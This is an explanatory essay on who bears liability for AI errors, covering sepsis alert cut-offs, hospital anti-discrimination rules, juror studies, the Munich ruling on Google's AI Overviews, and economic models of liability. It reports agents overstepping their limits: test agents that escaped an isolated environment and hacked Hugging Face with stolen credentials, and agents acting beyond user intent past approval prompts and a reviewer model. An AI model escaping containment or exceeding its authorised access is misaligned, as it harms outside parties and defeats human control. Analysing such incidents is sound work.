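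Contracts can then move the cost back to the hospital. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that protected software vendors even from the consequences of faults they knew about. Such a clause doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it, but it can require the hospital to reimburse the vendor. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small rural hospital probably has to accept both the standard contract and the standard cut-off.

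Professional bodies disagree about where responsibility should lie. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and that anyone who forces doctors to use a system should be liable if the requirement stops doctors from limiting the harm. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, said in 2024 that doctors are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. These positions are compatible for an eye test that no doctor reads, but they conflict for a sepsis alert, because a doctor can't explain following or rejecting an alert that never appeared.

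### A discrimination rule for hospitals

Section 92.210, a federal rule that the US health department issued in 2024, puts the duty on providers that receive federal money, including through Medicare. They may not use decision-support tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. When the department proposed the rule, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but might be liable for decisions that relied on them.

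A hospital would have to identify Epic's sepsis model because it uses the patient's age. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, a cut-off of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34.

This may be lawful and even reasonable. Sepsis was ten times rarer in the younger group, which had only 54 cases, and an alert for a young patient was more likely to be correct. Lowering the cut-off for young patients would catch more of their sepsis cases, but the hospital would then have to justify treating people differently by age. The vendor could study this much more easily, since it could pool data from hundreds of hospitals, but the rule doesn't require it to.

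The duty to identify tools covers only those that use a protected trait as an input, so it would not cover one like the health-risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by predicting costs instead of illness. Luan and colleagues, who also model how this liability affects developers, say it is unsettled how far the rule's general ban reaches such tools.

The rule was still in force in October 2026, but federal enforcement has weakened. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Lenders' regulators have retreated too, but they removed their rule, while the health department has kept its own. A hospital that never checks its tools now runs little risk of a federal investigation, although a later administration could enforce the rule again without rewriting it.

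### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682 participants). They randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

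| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often it misses things | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it, and how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Overruling a correct AI made the radiologist look clearly worse in both cases. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not reliably protect them, since the small differences from using no AI could be due to chance. Information about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case, but the improvements in the cancer case were too small to be sure of.

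These results give a rough estimate of the extra loss that McLaughlin and Spiess assumed for people who contradict an algorithm. A missed bleed was about 1.3 times as likely to count against the radiologist when the AI had correctly flagged it as when no AI was used. If a miss is otherwise as bad as 49 false alarms, a radiologist who treated a miss on a flagged scan as 1.3 times worse would act on flagged scans at a bleed probability of about 1.5% instead of 2%. The shift is modest for one patient, but a radiologist reads thousands of scans a year. The pressure is mostly toward acting on flags, because patients rarely sue over an unnecessary follow-up scan.

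Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculation. Suppose a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's advice bears a loss of 100, while one who follows wrong advice bears only 50 because the manufacturer shares the blame. The doctor is then legally safer following the advice whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. If the doctor has only one alternative and both mistakes are equally harmful, the patient would want the advice followed only when that chance is above one in two. When the chance is between one in three and one in two, the doctor's legal interest conflicts with the patient's health.

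The calculation depends on the figure of 50, which the juror study gives reason to doubt. Blame hardly fell in that study when an AI had made the same mistake, so the true figure may be closer to 100 and the conflict smaller. Price and colleagues would add that following the AI when it departs from standard care can be riskier than ignoring it.

An earlier experiment partly supports them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports that doctors looked more reasonable when they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than when they rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care gave doctors no similar protection. Before lay jurors, then, doctors seem at least as safe accepting the AI's advice as rejecting it.

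The order of work also affects how people judge a radiologist's mistake. In a 2026 follow-up by members of Bernstein's team, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% of participants sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI. Reading twice may also improve care, since radiologists judge more independently when the AI serves as a second reader, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. But it takes longer, and saving time is a main reason for buying the tool.

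Like the crash experiments, these studies used short descriptions instead of trials, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, but doctors who have heard the figures may still practise more defensively.

### Should the doctor stay responsible?

One reason to keep the doctor responsible is that the doctor may notice signs at the bedside that the score leaves out. Experiments such as Skitka and colleagues' also suggest that people check an automated aid more carefully when they must answer for the result. If the doctor is responsible, patients can sue a known, insured person or the hospital without first having to work out how an algorithm works. And a vendor that had to pay for every missed case might send nurses too many alerts.

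But the doctor seldom chose the tool or its cut-off. The law is also inconsistent about what doctors can do. The FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device partly because a doctor has no time to check its reasoning, yet a malpractice court may ask why the doctor did not question it. Blaming the doctor can encourage needless tests, and the vendor learns nothing from it. If the vendor has a hold-harmless clause, it might never pay for a badly chosen default.

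The argument from the bedside is persuasive when a doctor sees an alert or could have noticed symptoms. It fails when a patient showed no clear signs and their score stayed just below the cut-off. The hospital should answer for keeping or changing that cut-off and for having enough staff to respond to alerts. The vendor should answer for its accuracy claims and the default it recommended.

Hospitals could make this division workable by recording who chose each cut-off, what evidence they used, and how many missed cases they expected. The family of the patient with a 10% risk of sepsis could then see that the hospital had kept the vendor's cut-off of 0.20, and whether anyone had told the doctor.

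## General-purpose assistants and agents: who says the work is good enough?

A sepsis model does one task, so its vendor can at least measure how often it succeeds. People may use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft a will, plan a holiday or repair a company's database, and the developers listed few of these uses in advance. Most of this work has no official acceptance threshold. Researchers have measured how often radiologists miss a cancer, but a small business that asks an assistant to check a lease has no comparable figure for how often paralegals make mistakes.

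The user of a general-purpose assistant is usually also the operator, who sets the task, looks over the result and relies on it. The affected party may be someone else, such as a company that the assistant wrongly calls a fraud. Agents affect more people because they carry out many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

### What developers test before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework listing the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards before releasing a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model that regularly misread tax rules could pass.

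The developers also write these standards and can change them. Under its own framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would not help if its rivals carried on. Anthropic may be right, but a hospital that relied on the promise had no say in the change.

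Governments have mostly asked developers to write down their standards. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Both resemble the American bill that would let carmakers choose the acceptance criteria in their safety cases.

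For ordinary quality, developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These scores have no pass mark. A company can release a model that answers 70% or 90% of a set of medical questions correctly, and nobody outside the company has to agree that this is good enough.

### Terms that ask the customer to check

The contract then leaves the checking to the customer. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 tell users not to rely on its models' outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". Microsoft's October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot describe the assistant as "for entertainment purposes only". OpenAI's terms also cap its liability to a user at $100 or the last year's fees, whichever is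 greater, though consumer law in many countries restricts such caps.

A programmer can run the code an assistant writes to see whether it works. But people often turn to an assistant because they cannot do the task themselves, and someone who reads no Polish can't check a translation into Polish. If they follow the terms of use and pay a translator to confirm every sentence, they save very little. The terms therefore set a standard of care that many customers will not meet, and the developer knows this when it decides the model is ready.

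### The approval prompt as a cut-off

An agent that is about to delete a file or send a payment may ask for permission first. The developer sets this operating cut-off by deciding which actions trigger the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a project's files without asking, but by default it asks before editing them or running most commands. OpenAI tested Operator, an early web agent, on 607 tasks before releasing it in January 2025. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where OpenAI thought it should, and OpenAI judged that sufficient.

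A developer has reason to make its agent ask for approval too rarely, because customers dislike interruptions and the developer bears little of the loss when the agent deletes the wrong folder. But it also has reason to make the agent ask about everything, because every click on "yes" is evidence that the customer agreed.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. To measure attention, a researcher would have to plant harmful requests or question people about what they had just approved. A 2012 study of Android users by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues questioned people this way. Only 17% of participants looked at the permissions when they installed an app, and in an online survey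 just 3% could answer every question about what the permissions meant.

People also stop answering prompts as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions in advance in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from gate to switch. That may be a sensible use of attention when mistakes are easy to undo, but interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

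Anthropic's answer was a second model that reviews actions in place of the person, and Anthropic again chose the cut-off. In its tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is a large improvement for someone who had switched off every prompt, but it could be worse for someone who read each prompt carefully.

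The person who approves an AI's action may have to answer for the result. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 whose assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The user taps "Yes" and declines to look at the technical details. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been running partly through a defence contractor's network. A prosecutor would have trouble building a case against the user, because the main American computer-crime law covers intentional access. A negligence claim would be easier to bring, and California's AB 316 would stop both the user and the developer from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

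The user in the story approved a goal without seeing the means. A better prompt would have shown that the agent wanted to connect through a neighbour's equipment. User approval was one of several safeguards that OpenAI researchers recommended for agents in 2023. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) lists three others from their paper: limits on what an agent can do, records that people can follow, and a way to interrupt the agent. A limit on joining unknown networks would have protected the contractor even if the user approved the request carelessly.

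### A bar that outsiders set

Outsiders can also set a standard for the work itself. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

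The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Whether 41.3% is good enough depends on what it costs to check the work. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and the client hires the freelancer if the attempt fails.

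| Cost of checking the agent's work | Average cost at 2.5% success | Average cost at 41.3% success | Success rate at which trying the agent first pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $665 | $432 | 13% |
| $300 | $905 | $672 | 53% |

A client who can judge a logo at a glance should already try the agent first, but one who needs an engineer to inspect a drawing should still hire the freelancer. A client who accepts the agent's work without checking it would get work below the professional standard in 59 of 100 projects, without knowing which ones.

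The index gives customers a figure for the kind of work they might buy, which they can compare across developers. It doesn't record how bad the failures are, so an ugly logo counts the same as a drawing of a staircase that would collapse. It also isn't a release standard, so Anthropic could have released the model at 21% or at 5%.

### Google and the Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026, somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a model-written summary shown with the search results, began with "Yes" and said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The model had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first page cited didn't mention the publisher. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), it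 is undisputed that Google's search box suggested this search to anyone who typed the company's name.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. A similar summary appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction against Google, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had long held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious breach. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the judges decided an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. If Google weren't responsible,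 the publishers would also have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made those claims.

Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the listener could have looked it up. The summary read as a complete answer and contained no warning, so readers had little reason to check. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every summary.

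The defence also has a practical weakness. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A reader who followed the links would often have been unable to confirm even a true answer. The court pointed out that Google could have compared the summary with its sources. Google failed to do so even after the complaint. The judges left open whether Google must make this comparison before anyone complains. This matters for the threshold because, if the duty begins only with a complaint, Google can publish summaries unchecked and correct them only after someone objects.

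The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban a claim about a debt collection agency because it considered the claim not damaging enough to make Google prove it true. Google told The Decoder that the great majority of its summaries are accurate, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

Other German courts have faced related cases.

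| Court | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | September 2025 | Accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but found this one not false |
| Hamburg | September 2025 | Applied personality rights to a chatbot's invention |
| Hamm | May 2026 | Found a similar duty in unfair-competition law, and allowed an appeal |
| Munich | May 2026 | Held Google directly liable |
| Berlin | June 2026 | Rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results |

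Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the first four as converging but leaves out Berlin. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought that users understand an AI summary as drawn from other people's websites, and that the search company only supplies the technical framework. The law firm finds this view closer to the traditional distinction between publishers and intermediaries, and warns that liability for every output would make search companies too restrictive. The Munich reasoning seems stronger where the model invents a claim, since no website supplied it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in the Hamm appeal.

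Some commentators want the Munich approach to spread. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company should answer for an AI agent as it would for an employee. He cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, although the airline had called the chatbot a separate legal entity. The case placed responsibility on the deployer, but did not decide what a chatbot's developer owes an airline that bought it. Schneier also calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower.

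### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents had escaped an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

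California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

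The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But Californian courts can count far more violations than that. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under the state's consumer laws because the judges counted individual misleading communications about its pelvic implants. The court orders could matter more than either sum, since they would give a judge a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

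A release standard would not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm happened during testing. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI was still evaluating it. Frameworks that focus on release therefore leave out the earlier decision about how secure the laboratory must be before anyone runs the test. OpenAI made that decision alone, although Hugging Face, an outside company, bore part of the harm.

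### Why it is hard to hold a developer liable

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that legal experts doubt American law covers agents that go astray. If the White House adds no rules and the experts are right, some victims will have neither a regulator nor a legal claim. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also find the law inadequate, and Rossini sees the gaps as most serious for the companies that develop models.

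Part of the difficulty is that a victim has to find out whose agent was responsible. Arbel and colleagues tell a story in which agents from several companies worked together, some no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that authorised the connection. They propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, so anyone could trace a contract or payment to the human owners. This would work well for agents that rely on courts to enforce their contracts. It would help less with an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, because a hacker can use a stolen password without a certificate.

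Mukherjee and Chang would stop trying to separate the person's contribution from the machine's when it can't be done with reasonable records. For injuries, they favour sector-specific schemes that pay victims without proof of fault. Victims would benefit, but somebody still has to decide who pays into each scheme. Records of prompts and approvals may also make it possible to separate the contributions more often than Mukherjee and Chang expect.

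### When a developer agrees to pay

Developers do accept liability for one kind of bad output, copyright infringement. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued by copyright holders over Copilot's output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. It later extended the promise to customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar offers to paying business customers.

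Microsoft pays only if customers keep the built-in content filters on and do not try to produce infringing material. Customers who build their own products must also take further precautions that Microsoft specifies, such as testing for copied text. This protection therefore depends on Microsoft's own cut-offs staying in place, much as the maker of the diabetic eye test accepts liability for a threshold that clinics cannot change.

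This arrangement suits copyright because the developer chose the training data, and no customer could compare a paragraph with every published book. The same reasoning would apply to many factual errors, but the promise doesn't cover them. Microsoft pays the publisher if Copilot drafts a contract that copies a textbook, but the customer bears the loss if the draft leaves out a clause they needed.

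### Who controls the context?

Developers argue that the customer determines most of what can go wrong. The same sentence about drug doses may be used in a novel or on a hospital ward. The customer writes the instructions, supplies the documents and decides whether an agent can only read a bank account or also make payments from it. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other grounds. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, according to Action News Jax. A developer held responsible for every use might refuse to help with medicine or law, even for people who have no doctor or lawyer.

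This is a good reason to hold customers responsible for the access they grant and the checks they skip. It is a much weaker reason to hold them responsible for faults in the model, because they cannot test it as its developer can. Suppose an agent destroys data in one task out of 10,000. A firm that tries it on 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen at all. A developer whose customers run a million tasks a day could find about 100 cases in a day if it checked for them. The developer also knows how earlier versions misbehaved, and it can replace the model after the firm has finished testing.

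The firm could reasonably be held responsible for giving the agent access to its only copy of the data, and the developer for a fault that it could have found and did not disclose. The firm's choices and contract would not help a company in Hugging Face's position, which had not given the agents a task, agreed to any terms or seen a prompt.

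## Which liability rules give developers a reason to improve the system?

Economists who study accident law argue that whoever can reduce a harm most cheaply should pay for it, because that party then gains by reducing it. The developer of an AI system can often find and correct a fault far more cheaply than its customers can, and in those cases the principle makes the developer pay for the harm. If a $10,000 test would prevent $50,000 of damage, a developer that must pay for the damage will run the test without anyone ordering it to.

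The principle is harder to apply when two parties can each reduce the harm, as when a vendor could build a better sepsis model and a hospital could check its output more carefully. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared liability rules only by the incentives they give to reduce accident losses, leaving aside legal costs and fairness. Economists now study AI in much the same way, and they repeatedly find that if one party pays for all the harm, the other has no financial reason to take care.

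### An example with two precautions

Suppose an AI tool causes outsiders an average of 10 units of harm each time someone relies on it for a decision. The developer can cut this to 4 by spending 2 per decision on better data and testing, but buyers can't tell whether it has. The operator can spend 1 to review the tool's output, which prevents half of the remaining harm.

| Who pays for the harm | What happens | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
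|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Neither acts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Operator | Operator reviews | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Developer | Developer improves the tool | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Developer, unless the operator skipped the review | Both act | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If the operator is liable, it will review, because a review costs 1 and saves 5. It would also pay up to 3 extra for an improved tool, which is more than the improvement costs. But buyers can't verify a developer's claim to have improved the tool, so they won't pay extra and no developer improves it. If the developer is liable, it improves the tool, but the operator has nothing to gain from a review.

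Under the last rule, an operator who skipped the review would pay for the remaining harm of 4, so the review is worth its cost of 1. The developer expects the operator to review, and so expects to pay 5 if it leaves the tool alone and 2 if it improves it. Improving the tool costs the developer 2, which is less than the 3 it saves.

With these numbers, no fixed percentage split of liability gets both the operator and the developer to act. The operator will review an improved tool only if it pays for more than half of the harm, and, given that review, the developer will improve the tool only if it pays for more than two thirds. If a review cost 0.5 instead of 1, a split of 30% for the operator and 70% for the developer would work.

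The rule that gets both the developer and the operator to act also requires a court that can tell whether the operator did the review. If operators can tick a "reviewed" box at a cost of 0.1 without reading anything, they will. The total is then 6.1, slightly worse than if the developer had to pay. A log of approvals is weak evidence of review because it records only clicks.

The rule also works in reverse, with the operator paying unless the developer failed to improve the tool. Both parties still act and the total is still 5, but the court now has to judge the tool's quality. Which version is better depends partly on whether a review or an improvement is easier to prove.

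### Why the best rule may change as AI improves

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies this problem in a fuller model. A user, such as an engineer, must choose between a safe design that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a profit but may injure other people. The AI recommends the right design unless it is hallucinating, in which case its recommendation is no better than a coin toss.

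The engineer can pay to check the recommendation. A check exposes some hallucinations, but finding one shows only that the advice is worthless, not which design is right. If the risky design hurts somebody, the engineer's reputation also suffers, no matter who pays the victims. The developer can raise the AI's reliability above a publicly known baseline, but buyers can't see by how much. The model assumes that there is only one developer and that everyone is rational and can pay any damages in full.

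If the engineer is liable, they check the AI and take risks exactly when this is worthwhile, given the tool they have. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because buyers can't see it and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but less than is ideal, because it ignores part of the benefit to the engineer. An engineer with little reputation at stake then follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

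In the paper's numerical illustration, the risky option earns 4 and goes wrong 30% of the time, doing 20 of harm to others and 4 to the decision-maker's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, the paper's formulas imply that operator liability gives the better overall result until the AI's baseline reliability reaches about 65%, and developer liability does after that. (An AI that is reliable 65% of the time gives the right answer about 83% of the time, since half of its coin tosses come out right.)

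This happens because checks find less as the AI improves, so it matters less whether anyone makes them. The developer's investment is then the main thing left for the law to encourage. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better once the baseline is high enough. It is also always better for activities worth doing even without the AI's advice, because the operator then acts the same way under either rule.

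The simpler example shows the same change. Suppose a later tool causes only 1.6 units of harm per decision, and the developer can cut this to 1.2 by spending 0.1. A review still costs 1 and catches half the harm.

| Who pays for the harm | Total with the early tool | Total with the later tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 6 | 1.6 |
| Developer | 6 | 1.3 |
| Developer, unless the operator skipped the review | 5 | 1.7 |
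| Operator, unless the developer skipped the improvement | 5 | 1.3 |

The third rule was one of the best for the early tool but is the worst for the later one. Operators keep reviewing to avoid paying for the harm, even though a review now costs more than it saves. De Chiara and colleagues likewise find that this rule leads to too much checking, and that once the AI is good enough for operators to stop checking, the developer no longer has to pay and stops investing. A lawmaker who imposes a duty to review should therefore plan to revisit it.

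They also point out that the court may need to establish what the review found, as well as whether it took place. Otherwise an engineer who discovers that the AI was hallucinating could go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay.

### How developer liability can reduce use of AI

De Chiara and colleagues show that operators may use AI less when somebody else pays for its mistakes. An engineer who isn't liable gains less from checking the AI's work, and knows in advance that they won't bother. But a mistake could still ruin their reputation, so they may choose the safe design instead of using the AI. If the engineer were liable, checking would be worthwhile, and with that check the AI might be good enough to use.

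A developer that expects customers to be reckless at its expense may also hold the product back by setting a price so high that nobody buys. In the numerical illustration, an AI with a baseline reliability between about 14% and 23% is used only if the operator is liable. It's debatable how much society loses without an AI that weak, but in the model it would be worth using with a careful operator.

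De Chiara and colleagues show that when human checking improves, the developer may respond by cutting its investment more than the improvement justifies.

In this model, operator liability alone would give the developer a reason to improve the AI if buyers could see how accurate it was, because operators would pay more for a more accurate tool. An independent test that buyers trusted could therefore partly replace developer liability. A vendor's own figures are a poor substitute for such a test. Hospitals found that Epic's first sepsis model was much less accurate than Epic had reported.

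People who use AI for their own affairs are in much the same position as a liable operator, since they already bear the loss when it goes wrong. A small business that loses money because an assistant misread its lease has a strong reason to check the next answer. But its caution rewards careful developers only if it can tell them apart from careless ones.

### Operators who trust the tool too much

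*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) considers a different weakness: operators know how much the manufacturer has invested in quality but overestimate how often the algorithm is right. After a favourable prediction, the operator can make a mental effort to judge whether a risky decision is worthwhile in the case at hand. For example, a doctor might accept a diagnosis of cancer but ask whether this patient would benefit from aggressive treatment.

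If operators had no such bias, making them fully liable would work well. They would pay what a better algorithm was worth to them, and the manufacturer would build it. But an operator who overrates the algorithm pays too little for improvements. In the example with the early tool, suppose buyers can see the improvement but believe the tool does half the harm it actually does. They would pay only 1.5 extra for an improvement that costs 2, although it would save them 3.

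Making the manufacturer fully liable corrects this, but the operator then stops using their judgement. When that judgement is worth having, the best split gives the operator just enough liability to keep them using it and the manufacturer the rest. This compromise still leaves the quality of the algorithm below the ideal. If the operator's judgement isn't worth the effort, the manufacturer should bear all the liability.

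Obidzinski and Oytana find that a negligence rule usually does better than any split of liability. Under this rule, the manufacturer pays if the algorithm falls below a set standard of quality, and otherwise the operator pays. This is the fourth rule in the table above, and it did as well as any other for both tools. However, somebody has to set the standard. If it is too low, the manufacturer builds a poor algorithm and the overconfident operator doesn't notice. If it is too high, the manufacturer may ignore it and pay for the harm, and operators who expect this stop using their judgement.

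Courts would also struggle to tell whether a wrong prediction came from careless development, biased data or misuse. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that a split of liability may be easier to set because it requires knowing only what will keep operators making an effort, but that is also hard to know in practice.

Publishing the AI's accuracy solves the problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, but in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, operators would still trust the algorithm too much after reading the figures. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many real operators would do the same, so accuracy figures in a manual are unlikely to be enough.

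### Liability for unequal accuracy

Some laws place the duty only on the operator's side. Section 92.210, for example, bars American healthcare providers from discriminating through decision-support tools. Luan and colleagues ask whether such a rule also gives the developer a reason to improve the tool. In their model, an AI tool serves two groups of patients, and improving its accuracy for the disadvantaged group costs more, for instance because there is less data about them. The developer earns a fee each time a doctor uses the tool. The doctor is liable for following a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient, but only if the tool is less accurate for that group.

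Doctors in this model consult the AI only when they are unsure which of two treatments is right. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time for disadvantaged patients, and using it carries a burden equal to 5% of the benefit of the right treatment. Without liability, doctors consult it when they put the chance that the first treatment is right between 25% and 75%. If they face a penalty for following a wrong recommendation, equal to half the benefit of the right treatment, that range narrows to 35% to 65%. If doctors' estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, liability reduces use of the tool from 50% of disadvantaged patients to 30%.

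The developer loses fees when this happens, so it has a reason to improve the tool. If it raised the tool's accuracy for these patients to 90%, doctors would use it for 60% of them despite the liability. Luan and colleagues find that under certain conditions, use first falls as liability rises and then recovers. While liability is low, the developer has little reason to invest, so use falls as doctors become more cautious. As liability rises further, the developer invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group and eventually switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes this liability.

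A weak rule can therefore be worse for disadvantaged patients than either no rule or a strong one. The gradual fall and recovery in use happens only when the developer's fee per use is in a middle range. If the fee is high, the developer responds so strongly that use rises from the start. The model also assumes that doctors know how accurate the tool is for each group. Few doctors know this, so they might respond to a vague legal threat by using the tool less for all patients.

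Regulators could skip these steps and require equal accuracy. Suppose the groups are the same size, improvement costs twice as much for the disadvantaged group, and the developer would otherwise choose an accuracy of 90% for the advantaged group and 70% for the disadvantaged group. By the model's formulas, the developer would choose about 77% for both under the mandate, so the advantaged group would lose 13 points while the disadvantaged group would gain only 7.

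Even the patients who get a more accurate tool may be worse off. If doctors earn money each time they use the AI, they will use the improved tool more often, including for patients whose likely benefit is smaller than the cost and stress. Luan and colleagues show that the mandate can harm both groups on average when the doctors' liability is low and the developer's fee is moderate. With a higher fee, the disadvantaged group gains. The mandate would also help that group if using AI cost doctors money instead of earning them money, so part of the problem comes from how insurers pay doctors, not from the mandate itself.

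### What liability did to medical devices

These models are all theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how liability changes the quality of AI products. The closest evidence comes from medical devices. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Vitek's implants had caused widespread problems, and patients who could no longer collect from it sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Silicone makers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

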